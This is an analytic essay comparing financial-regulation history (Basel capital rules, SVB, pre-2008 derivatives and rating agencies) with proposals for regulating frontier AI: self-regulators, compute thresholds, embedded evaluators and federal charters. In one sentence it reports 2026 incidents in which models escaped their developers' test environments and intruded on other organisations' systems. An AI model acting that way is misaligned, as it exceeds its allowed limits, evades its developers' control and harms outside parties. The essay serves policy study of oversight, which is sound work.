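Supporters of an AI version of FINRA mainly argue that it could act faster and hire better people than a government agency. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) says the model may be the right one because frontier AI develops on a different timescale from federal rule-making. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same money and freedom, but notes that it has repeatedly given them to self-regulators and never to a direct regulator.

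Thomas would let a self-regulator's supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate, so that the self-regulator couldn't stop after writing a few easy rules. This updates Douglas's idea that the government should hold its power in reserve while exchanges regulate themselves. The arrangement would work only if the supervisor knew enough to recognise a bad rule, and Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical knowledge. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing centre.

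Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule costs some firms more than others. In the NASDAQ case, however, dealers all benefited from avoiding odd eighths, so they did not report one another. AI companies might similarly leave a weak safety test in place if every one of them could pass it cheaply, even while competing hard on everything else.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but put conflicts of interest first among its unresolved problems. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the borrowers who paid credit rating agencies before 2008. A majority of public governors may not be enough, because they can acquire industry interests over time.

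The proposal by Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay to define what counts as safe, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and research institutions and non-profit groups would evaluate the models. Companies would have to commit both money and model access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome result. This addresses the conflict more directly than choosing a better board. But the evaluators would still need experts, most of whom work for the companies, and Nguyen and colleagues admit that no settled science of testing frontier models exists. An AI evaluator has to decide what evidence would show that a model is safe, whereas FINRA's examiners can compare a broker's trades with its records.

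In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts self-regulatory organisations only as one part of AI regulation. Steele, a former Treasury official, warns against rules that lock in an advantage for a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

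A coordinated slowdown in AI could also expose companies to antitrust charges. NASDAQ's dealers got into trouble for an understanding among competitors that kept prices high, and a slowdown would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back, even if its purpose was safety. The Moroccan news site Le360 reported that an industry body would need a law to protect its members from such charges. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has told companies that want to slow down to do so individually, which would avoid the antitrust problem but leave each one worried about falling behind. Thomas suggests that, as a temporary measure, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability while Congress worked on a permanent law.

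Making membership compulsory would also require a statute. Congress had created the SEC four years before it authorised the dealers' association, so NASD had a public supervisor from the start. The AI companies' Standards Authority would begin with no supervisor and no legal power over its members. A company could leave if it disliked a ruling, and the Authority's rules would not bind companies that never joined.

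Giving such a body legal power raises a constitutional problem, because Congress generally cannot give a private organisation coercive power without government supervision. Cato cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Courts might well demand similar review of decisions to block an AI model, since these could cost the developer billions of dollars. Each decision that needs government approval would reduce the time saved by using a private regulator.

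Cato would divide the work among several private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk under the agency that already deals with it. Public officials would keep the power to block a model or punish a company. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) had already proposed making AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. Competition might improve the tests, but companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient tester, so the government would have to check the testers' results.

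Even a compulsory review before release could come too late. In several of the 2026 incidents, models broke out of their developers' test environments and intruded on other organisations' systems. A 30-day review before public release would not have covered models that companies were still testing. Thomas would therefore require safety evaluations for models that developers use only internally, and Nguyen and colleagues want evaluators to have access to unreleased systems. Both proposals would give an AI regulator a task that FINRA does not have, since a broker can do little harm to investors before it opens for business.

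## Bank capital rules: international standards and the ways around them, 1974 to 2026

No regulator had the power over international banks that the SEC had over American securities dealers. On 26 June 1974 German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had paid it German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. Herstatt closed in the late afternoon, when it was still morning in New York, so the dollars never arrived. Lending between banks in New York stopped and several other institutions nearly collapsed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*.

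At the end of 1974, the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Goodhart, the Committee's historian, writes that they were mainly worried about Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international flows of money could continue. The Committee has no legal power over any bank. Its members agree on standards, which each country then has to write into its own rules. Their first agreement, in 1975, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between its home country and the host country, but set no minimum for capital.

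### Why a common rule took until 1988

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. Suppose a bank funds loans of 100 with 8 of capital and 92 of deposits. If borrowers fail to repay 6, the owners bear the whole loss. With only 4 of capital, the owners would lose 4, and depositors or whoever insures the deposits would lose the other 2. But a profit of 1 is a 25% return on capital of 4 and only 12.5% on capital of 8, so owners can gain by keeping capital low while outsiders bear part of the risk.

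In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could not repay their debts to foreign banks. The Committee worried that the main international banks' capital was shrinking while their risks grew. But a country that raised its capital requirements alone would put its banks at a disadvantage. Suppose shareholders expect 15% a year and depositors 5%. A loan of 100 funded with 4 of capital and 96 of deposits costs the bank 5.4 a year. With 8 of capital and 92 of deposits it costs 5.8, so a foreign bank with less capital could charge the borrower 0.4 percentage points less. This example overstates the disadvantage, because shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer bank. American bankers still complained that Japanese rivals with less capital were taking their business.

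In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint proposal for a capital standard. Every large international bank wanted to operate in New York and London, and the two governments could apply the standard to foreign banks there. Other countries risked having to meet a standard they had not helped to write. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, a country that stayed out could lose access to a market. Japan joined the negotiations and won a concession that let its banks count as capital 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned.

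The Committee published a draft in December 1987, and the governors approved the final version in July 1988. This accord, now called Basel I, required banks to have capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The Committee wanted both to make banks safer and to remove "a source of competitive inequality", according to the *History of the Basel Committee* published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's main international banks met the minimum, and nearly every country with such banks eventually adopted the rule.

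The 1992 deadline came 18 years after Herstatt failed, but that failure mainly exposed gaps in supervision between countries. The delay was about ten years if counted from the debt crisis, when thin capital became the Committee's main concern.

### How banks got around the risk weights

From 1985 American regulators had required capital of 5.5% of a bank's total assets, whatever those assets were. A government bond and a loan to a struggling company needed the same capital, which encouraged banks to hold the riskier asset because it paid more. Basel I instead gave each type of asset a weight: 0% for the bonds of most rich countries' governments, 20% for claims on their banks, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for company loans. The requirement was

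capital = amount × risk weight × 8%

A bank with 100 of mortgages therefore needed 100 × 50% × 8%, or 4 of capital. Banks could also sell mortgages to a trust, which issued securities backed by the borrowers' payments. The top-rated securities were paid first, and some of them had a risk weight of only 20%. A bank with 100 of these needed 1.6 of capital.

Suppose two banks each sell 100 of mortgages and buy 100 of top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages. Their combined capital requirement falls from 8 to 3.2, although both still depend on similar households repaying their loans. Alternatively, a bank could keep its 4 of capital and buy 250 of the securities. A 2% loss on those securities would cost 5 and leave it insolvent, whereas the same percentage loss on its original 100 of mortgages would have used up half of its capital.

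This is regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity so that it falls under a weaker rule while the risk stays much the same. The lower risk weight was partly justified because investors in the trust's lower-ranking securities took the first losses. But that justification depended on rating agencies correctly estimating how large the losses could be, and the 2008 crisis showed that they often had not.

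The weights of 50% and 20% come from Basel I as American regulators applied it. Securities guaranteed by the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had the 20% weight from the start. In 2001 the regulators extended it to securities from private issuers if they had one of the two highest ratings. The standard method in the second edition, Basel II, narrowed the gap by cutting the weight for mortgages to 35%, so a bank needed 2.8 of capital for every 100 of mortgages. Basel II also let large banks use other methods, some of which gave top-rated securities a much lower weight than 20%. American banks had barely begun to apply Basel II when the crisis came, so it cannot explain much of what they did beforehand.

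Banks also arbitraged the rules on promises to lend. Basel I required no capital for an unused credit line that lasted a year or less, so banks offered 364-day lines and renewed them.

### Internal models, simpler limits and stress tests

The Committee responded to arbitrage partly by making the measure more precise. From 1996 it allowed banks to use their own statistical models to calculate capital for trading risks. Basel II, published in 2004 after nearly six years of preparation and long consultation with the industry, extended this to loans. A bank with approved models could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and put the result into a formula. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold, so it gained by being optimistic. The Committee's own studies later found what BIS calls a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' calculations.

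Basel III, published in 2010 and completed in 2017, added a cruder limit as a backstop. This limit, the leverage ratio, requires capital of at least 3% of everything the bank holds, regardless of risk. The table applies both limits to a bank that holds 100 of a single asset. It uses the older risk weights for simplicity.

| Asset | Risk-weighted requirement | Leverage requirement | Capital needed |
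|---|---|---|---|
| **Government bonds** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Top-rated mortgage securities** | 1.6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Mortgages** | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Company loans** | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The leverage limit nearly doubles the capital behind the securities, so swapping mortgages for them saves 1 of capital instead of 2.4. But alone, it would bring back the old problem of the flat American rule, because company loans would need no more capital than government bonds. To evade both limits, a bank has to find an asset that appears safer and smaller on its books than it really is.

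Basel III also added layers of capital above the minimum. A bank that dips into its "conservation buffer" can stay open but has to restrict dividends and other payouts until it rebuilds the buffer. Banks also can't use internal models to reduce their total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method requires $8 of capital, a bank's models can lower that only to $5.80.

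The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also runs stress tests. It estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and bases part of the bank's capital requirement on the result. On 30 September 2026 its board voted 6 to 1 to change these tests (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite public comment on the scenarios every year and, from 2028, average each bank's last two results, so a sudden rise in a bank's estimated losses will have only half its effect in the first year.

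The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much changing the total. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against it, said it would significantly weaken the test, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Publishing the scenarios lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but it also gives banks time to arrange their business to suit the test.

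Nine years after the Committee completed Basel III, the United States had still not adopted the last parts. A 2023 draft would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 20%, and the banks lobbied hard against it. In March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies withdrew that draft and issued three new proposals, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that these would cut the current requirements by about 5%.

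On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The banks were still asking for changes, including to the treatment of credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as those on credit cards. The proposal would require capital for 10% of the unused amount, where the existing rule requires none. Banks say this would make them offer less credit, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis. A lawsuit accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the proposals. The Fed has asked the judge to dismiss it as premature (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

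### Silicon Valley Bank: recorded weaknesses, late action

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term securities, which carried little risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The risk weights in capital rules mainly measure the risk of default. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

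On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on securities it had sold, and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank, which had $212 billion in assets, on the morning of 10 March. The federal government then protected all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit.

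The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. (A finding is a formal notice that a bank has to correct a problem.) The record shows how slowly the warnings turned into action:

| Date | What the bank or its supervisors did |
|---|---|
| **From 2017** | The bank repeatedly broke its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk |
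| **2020 to 2022** | Examiners noted weaknesses in its handling of interest rates each year but gave only advice |
| **November 2021** | Supervisors issued six findings on its ability to meet withdrawals, and left that rating at satisfactory |
| **April 2022** | The bank changed its model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk |
| **From July 2022** | It repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, then switched to easier assumptions |
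| **August 2022** | Supervisors downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| **November 2022** | They issued a finding that its interest-rate model was unreliable |
| **March 2023** | The bank failed before supervisors delivered an enforcement agreement they had spent over seven months preparing |

Unlike the delay before Basel I, this governance lag occurred with the rules already in force. Supervisors had the power to act and had recorded many of the problems. The bank failed about 16 months after the six findings on withdrawals. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but concluded that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

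Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act partly because they wanted consensus and kept collecting more evidence. The bank also moved into a stricter category in 2021 as it grew, but the rules gave it a long transition. A new supervisory team, enlarged from about 8 people to 20, inherited good ratings from its predecessor and hesitated to reverse them so soon. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure also blamed a less assertive approach to supervision and the Fed's loosening of standards after a 2018 law. Those changes cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2011 the Fed's inspector general had examined 35 earlier bank failures and concluded that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time.

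Bowman, who opposes much of the tougher regulation that Barr, her predecessor, favoured, draws another lesson. In October 2026 she said that supervisors had known of the bank's main risks at least nine months before it failed, but that none of the 54 findings since 2019 addressed them, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the findings of November 2021 and November 2022, though she may mean that they criticised the bank's procedures and models without requiring it to reduce the risk itself. Her broader point, that nobody was clearly responsible for deciding when to act, is stronger. American regulators have since set new standards for issuing findings and, on 4 December, changed how they rate banks. These changes may help examiners concentrate on serious risks, but needing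 a stronger case before issuing a finding could also make them act later.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act uses a simple measure to decide which general-purpose models need the most oversight. Regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer then has to test it for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A common estimate of the computation is

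operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the threshold, while training one with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below it.

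Like a risk weight, the threshold uses an easily calculated number to stand in for a danger that is hard to measure. Developers can therefore lower the number without reducing the danger as much. They can train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the ways around a treaty limit on training runs would work here too. With a method that needed a quarter of the computation, the larger model would take only 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

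The comparison with mortgage securities is imperfect. Developers want efficient training anyway to save money, so a model can fall below the threshold without anyone trying to evade the rule. Basel's weights also drew on long experience of which loans go bad, whereas nobody has comparable data on how computation relates to harm. And capital requirements rise gradually with risk, while a model just below 10<sup>25</sup> operations has none of the extra duties unless regulators intervene.

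The Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable, and change the threshold as technology advances. Basel III suggests using two measures with different weaknesses, which for AI could be computation and capability tests, so that a developer who avoids one is still likely to be caught by the other. The Act also applies to models that foreign companies offer in Europe, much as New York and London could set terms for foreign banks. A company could avoid it by staying out of the European market, or by using its most capable model only internally, outside Europe.

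### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Large American banks have a similar arrangement, in which teams of government examiners work in their offices full time, read internal records and question staff. An evaluator inside an AI company could notice problems during training, long before a review of the finished product would find them.

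The main difference between bank examiners and AI evaluators is legal authority. Bank examiners can demand records, and obstructing them is a crime. Their agencies can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. An AI evaluator working at a company's invitation has none of these powers, and the company could end the arrangement. Evaluators who spend years among the people they assess may also come to share their outlook. That is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

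Silicon Valley Bank shows that having both access and legal authority may not be enough. AI companies could decide in advance what happens after a serious finding, just as Basel III sets rules for what happens when a bank dips into its conservation buffer. For example, a training run could stop automatically if the developer had not fixed a dangerous fault within a week. Speed matters more in AI than in banking, because a 16-month delay could span several generations of models.

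Unlike bank examiners, AI evaluators could publish their findings. American law keeps bank examiners' findings confidential, partly because bad news can start a run, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know about the 31 open findings. Publishing an AI evaluator's findings would not risk a run, although some details could help attackers. If an AI company let evaluators publish without its approval, customers and legislators could pressure it in ways the evaluators could not.

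### A bank-style charter for AI

On 1 October 2026 the American congresswoman Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, under a system modelled partly on national bank charters. This would give the government the legal authority that embedded evaluators lack. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026) calls for testing before release, continuous federal oversight and closure for companies that break the terms.

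*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a plan under which Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. Jayapal has said Amazon would have to sell one or the other, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026).

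The comparison with banking fits best on permission to operate. A bank must satisfy a regulator before it takes its first deposit, so the public does not have to wait for a disaster and then sue. The charter would apply the same principle to AI developers, and foreign companies would also need one to enter the American market.

The comparison with banks fits less well when a company has to close. When a bank fails, officials can move its insured deposits to another bank within days, and customers keep their money. Closing an AI company would not recall a model that thieves had copied or that the company had released openly. The shutdown order would work only on computers that the company or its suppliers controlled.

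Having Congress approve each large AI company also departs from modern banking practice. In the early 19th century, American state legislatures granted bank charters one at a time, and some applicants bribed legislators to get them. New York replaced this in 1838 with a system open to any applicant that met fixed conditions, and a federal official has granted national bank charters since the 1860s. Votes on individual AI companies could bring back the favouritism those reforms were meant to end.

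Jayapal's proposal is a framework rather than a bill, and it does not define "AI company". If the definition covered only firms that train models, a company could license a model from abroad and sell services built on it without a charter. If it covered every firm that adapts or resells a model, the new authority might have to supervise thousands of small businesses and could have few examiners left for the handful of companies that train the most capable models.

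## Derivatives and credit ratings before 2008: a warning that Congress overruled

Capital rules applied to banks, but a bank could hold less capital if it paid another firm to take on some of its risk. Banks did this with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. In 1998 an American regulator asked whether the private market in these contracts needed new rules. Congress stopped her from writing any and did not pass a general law to regulate that market until 2010, after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

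### How one seller's losses spread

Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands between each buyer and seller and pays if either defaults. Two firms can also negotiate a derivative privately, or "over the counter", which lets them set their own terms but means each has to trust the other to pay.

A credit default swap is an over-the-counter derivative that works much like insurance on a loan. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of a company's bonds and pays a seller $1 million a year for five years. If the company keeps up its payments, the seller keeps the fees. If the company defaults and its bonds fall to $40 million, the seller owes the bank the missing $60 million. Before 2008, American law did not require the seller to set aside reserves as an insurer would. A buyer did not have to own the bonds either, so any number of buyers could bet on the same default.

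Now suppose the seller makes this deal with ten banks. It earns $10 million a year and has $200 million to meet claims. When the company defaults, the seller owes $600 million and goes bankrupt, and each bank gets $20 million instead of $60 million. A bank with $30 million of capital has lost $40 million on bonds it thought were insured. It fails too, and its own lenders, who may never have heard of the seller, lose $10 million. No bank could have seen this danger in its own contract, and the other nine contracts were private.

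### The CFTC asks for comments

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American regulator of derivatives. In 1993, before she arrived, the commission had exempted many swaps from most of its rules, though not from those against fraud and manipulation. On 7 May 1998 it asked for public comment on whether the exemptions still made sense. Its request, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, included questions about clearing, capital, record-keeping, reporting and self-regulation.

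The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected the same day. In a statement from the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998), they expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction, and said they were prepared to seek legislation. The Treasury then drafted a bill to block the CFTC.

Born defended the review before a Senate committee in July (Born, 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). She said that members of the dealers' trade association had $28.7 trillion of three common kinds of derivative outstanding in mid-1997, more than twice as much as at the end of 1994. This is a notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and it is usually far more than the contracts are worth. In the example above, it would be $100 million for each contract. Born put the market value of the contracts at about 3% of the $28.7 trillion, or $860 billion.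 She also cited a government study of 360 losses by customers, 58% of which involved complaints about how dealers had sold the contracts.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, agreed that losses were likely. In a remark that Born quoted, he said on the day of the joint statement that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until something tested it, and that "eventually that's going to happen". But he thought that professional dealers had enough reason to check one another, and that banking and securities regulators already watched the largest of them.

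Born did not predict the 2008 crisis. Much of her testimony concerned fraud, less experienced customers and exemptions that no longer fitted the market. Credit default swaps were then a small part of that market. Congress's auditors had come closer in 1994, when they warned that the sudden failure of a large dealer could endanger other firms and might require a government rescue. Still, the CFTC had asked about capital and reporting, and better rules on both would have been useful ten years later.

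### The case against new rules

The most immediate objection was legal uncertainty. American law generally banned futures contracts traded away from an exchange. If a court decided that a swap was a future and that no exemption covered it, the contract might be illegal, and the firm that owed money on it could refuse to pay. The Securities Industry Association, a trade group, told the CFTC that a swap did not become a future merely because it served the same economic purpose, and that Congress had reserved that question for itself (SIA, 1998). Born answered that the exemption already protected contracts that met its terms, and that the doubtful contracts were those that had changed and no longer met them.

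Opponents also warned that the business would move abroad. This was plausible because two banks can sign a swap in London as easily as in New York. American rules might then have moved the risk to where American regulators could not monitor it, without reducing it. Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, added that the CFTC mainly oversaw farm commodities and knew less about finance than the agencies opposing it. InvestmentNews reported his complaint that the request had the "distinct flavor" of costly new regulation.

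These concerns did not require Congress to leave the market unregulated. It could have removed the doubt about whether swaps were enforceable by declaring them legally valid, while still requiring dealers to report them and hold collateral. The fear of losing business to London was harder to address without help from foreign governments, as bank regulators had found with capital requirements.

### Long-Term Capital Management and the law of 2000

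That September a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had built up $125 billion of securities and derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion, on less than $5 billion of capital. Neither its lenders nor federal regulators had known the full extent of its positions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden failure would spread losses through the markets, so it brought the fund's main creditors together, and fourteen of them put in $3.6 billion.

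This could have prompted new rules, but in October Congress barred the CFTC from issuing any on swaps until the following spring. The rescue had used private money, and few people outside finance had lost anything, so it may have looked like evidence that the industry could take care of itself. Born left office in 1999. That November, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, now under a new chairman, jointly recommended leaving most over-the-counter derivatives outside the CFTC's authority.

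Congress overruled the warning in December 2000 by passing the Commodity Futures Modernization Act as part of a large spending bill. The Act kept most private derivatives between large or sophisticated parties outside CFTC and SEC regulation, and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. Greenspan had said that a downturn would test the market, and the Act left regulators with few ways to find out beforehand how the market would perform in one.

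The notional value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide grew from about $72 trillion in mid-1998 to about $673 trillion in mid-2008, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Credit default swaps grew from almost nothing to $58 trillion by the end of 2007.

### AIG

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance company. Its derivatives division, AIG Financial Products, was based in London, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). Because AIG had excellent credit ratings, many buyers of the division's credit default swaps did not require upfront collateral. By the end of 2007, the division had sold protection on about $78 billion of securities built largely from mortgages. In August of that year, its head had told investors he could not imagine a reasonable scenario in which it would lose a dollar on those swaps.

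The contracts required AIG to hand over cash if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. As house prices fell, both happened. On 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the three main agencies cut AIG's rating, and its counterparties demanded billions of dollars more. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80% in the company. The government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion.

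The government later recovered its money and made a profit of about $23 billion. But in September 2008 taxpayers took on a risk they had not agreed to, and they might not have been repaid. The banks that had bought protection on mortgage securities received full value, so they lost nothing by relying on a seller that could not meet its promises.

Congress set up a ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that included Born. Its 2011 report concluded that derivatives had "contributed significantly to this crisis" (quoted in Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*). Only six members voted for the report (OL Reporter, *Commission Releases Final Report*, 2011). Born was one of them, so she was partly judging a dispute she had taken part in.

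The four dissenters gave derivatives regulation much less weight. Three blamed a worldwide credit bubble, bad mortgages and large firms that had all bet on housing. They pointed out that several European countries had housing bubbles and bank failures under different rules. The fourth, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed US government policies that encouraged risky mortgages. AIG's losses outside derivatives give the dissenters some support. The company also lost about $20 billion in a separate business that lent out its insurers' securities and invested the cash in mortgages, although state regulators already oversaw those insurers.

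The dissenters are probably right that rules on derivatives would not have prevented the housing crash. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that if AIG had been required to report its swaps and deposit collateral when it sold them, regulators could have seen how much risk one company was taking on, and AIG could not have afforded to sell as much protection.

### What the rating agencies were paid for

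The banks and investors who bought mortgage securities relied heavily on credit ratings. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) recounts how ratings became part of financial regulation. John Moody began rating railway bonds in 1909 and sold his opinions to investors. In the 1930s American regulators started using ratings to restrict what banks could own, and in the 1970s the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from a few approved agencies. Around the same time, the agencies began charging issuers of securities instead of investors.

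An issuer needed a good rating to sell to regulated buyers. It could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion on a mortgage security and hire the most generous one. The agency usually collected its full fee only if the sale went ahead. The investors who would suffer from an inaccurate rating had no say in the choice of agency, and they could not easily sue because courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech.

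The agencies also assumed far too weak a link between the failures of different mortgage securities. Suppose someone pools ten securities that each have a 5% chance of failing, and sells a top layer that loses money only if four or more fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.1%, low enough to seem to merit a top rating. If the ten always fail together, because falling house prices affect them all, the chance is 5%, about 50 times higher. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

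Payment by issuers does not explain all of this. Many banks kept large amounts of these securities and lost heavily, which suggests that they believed the ratings too. But an agency that doubted its own model had a commercial reason not to say so. The inquiry's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs" but also listed several other causes of the collapse, so Clark and Hadfield overstate its conclusion when they say it put the blame squarely on the agencies.

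### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over most of the market that Congress had exempted ten years earlier. Dealers had to register with regulators and report their swaps to central databases. Standardised swaps had to go through clearing houses, and many had to trade on open platforms. Parties to other swaps had to give each other collateral. The first clearing requirement took effect in March 2013, almost 15 years after Born's request for comment.

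In the earlier example, a clearing house would collect a deposit from the seller at the start and more cash whenever the bonds lost value. The seller could then make ten such promises only if it could keep up these payments on all of them. By the early 2020s, clearing houses handled roughly three-quarters of interest-rate derivatives worldwide and more than half of credit default swaps. Evangelos Benos, Richard Payne and Michalis Vasios found that dollar interest-rate swaps became cheaper to trade once American rules moved them onto open platforms.

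It is harder to tell whether the system is safer. The market turmoil of March 2020 did not produce another AIG, but central banks intervened on a huge scale. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing houses. In September 2018 one Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at a Nasdaq clearing house in Sweden, and other members lost €107 million they had paid into its default fund. AIG's mortgage contracts were too unusual to clear, so the rules on reporting and collateral would have mattered more in its case.

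The Act did less to change the rating agencies. It told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, created an SEC office to examine the agencies every year, and removed one of their protections against lawsuits. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in prospectuses for new asset-backed securities, although those prospectuses had to include ratings. Sales of some of these securities stopped within days, and the SEC waived the requirement. Clark and Hadfield add that the new office cannot bring enforcement cases itself and that its public reports did not name the agencies that broke the rules.

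Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang studied corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no sign that they had become more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, apparently to protect themselves from blame. The Senate had also voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law replaced the board with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

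### Paid auditors for AI

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had the rating agencies in mind when they proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. Clark was at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch, so the regulators would compete on price and convenience. The government would test whether the regulators achieved the required results and suspend or revoke the licences of those that failed.

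They draw three lessons from the rating agencies. Government supervision of private regulators needs enough money and independence, or the regulators will compete by lowering their standards. The government also has to keep the market competitive, unlike the ratings market, which two agencies dominated. And it has to be able to carry out its threats, which is difficult once the economy depends on a particular firm's approval. The SEC's retreat over prospectuses in 2010 illustrates this difficulty.

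The second lesson is hard to follow in frontier AI because there are few developers. If three developers buy oversight from one private regulator and two buy it from another, losing one client takes away a third or half of a regulator's income. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support competition.

Measuring results is a deeper problem, because catastrophes are too rare for a government to count them as it counts car accidents. Suppose strict oversight keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and lax oversight lets it rise to 1%. Over ten years, the strict regulator would have a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one 90%. The government would probably see no difference between them, much as investors saw few defaults on top-rated mortgage securities until 2007. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, a job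 Clark and Hadfield hoped to leave to the market.

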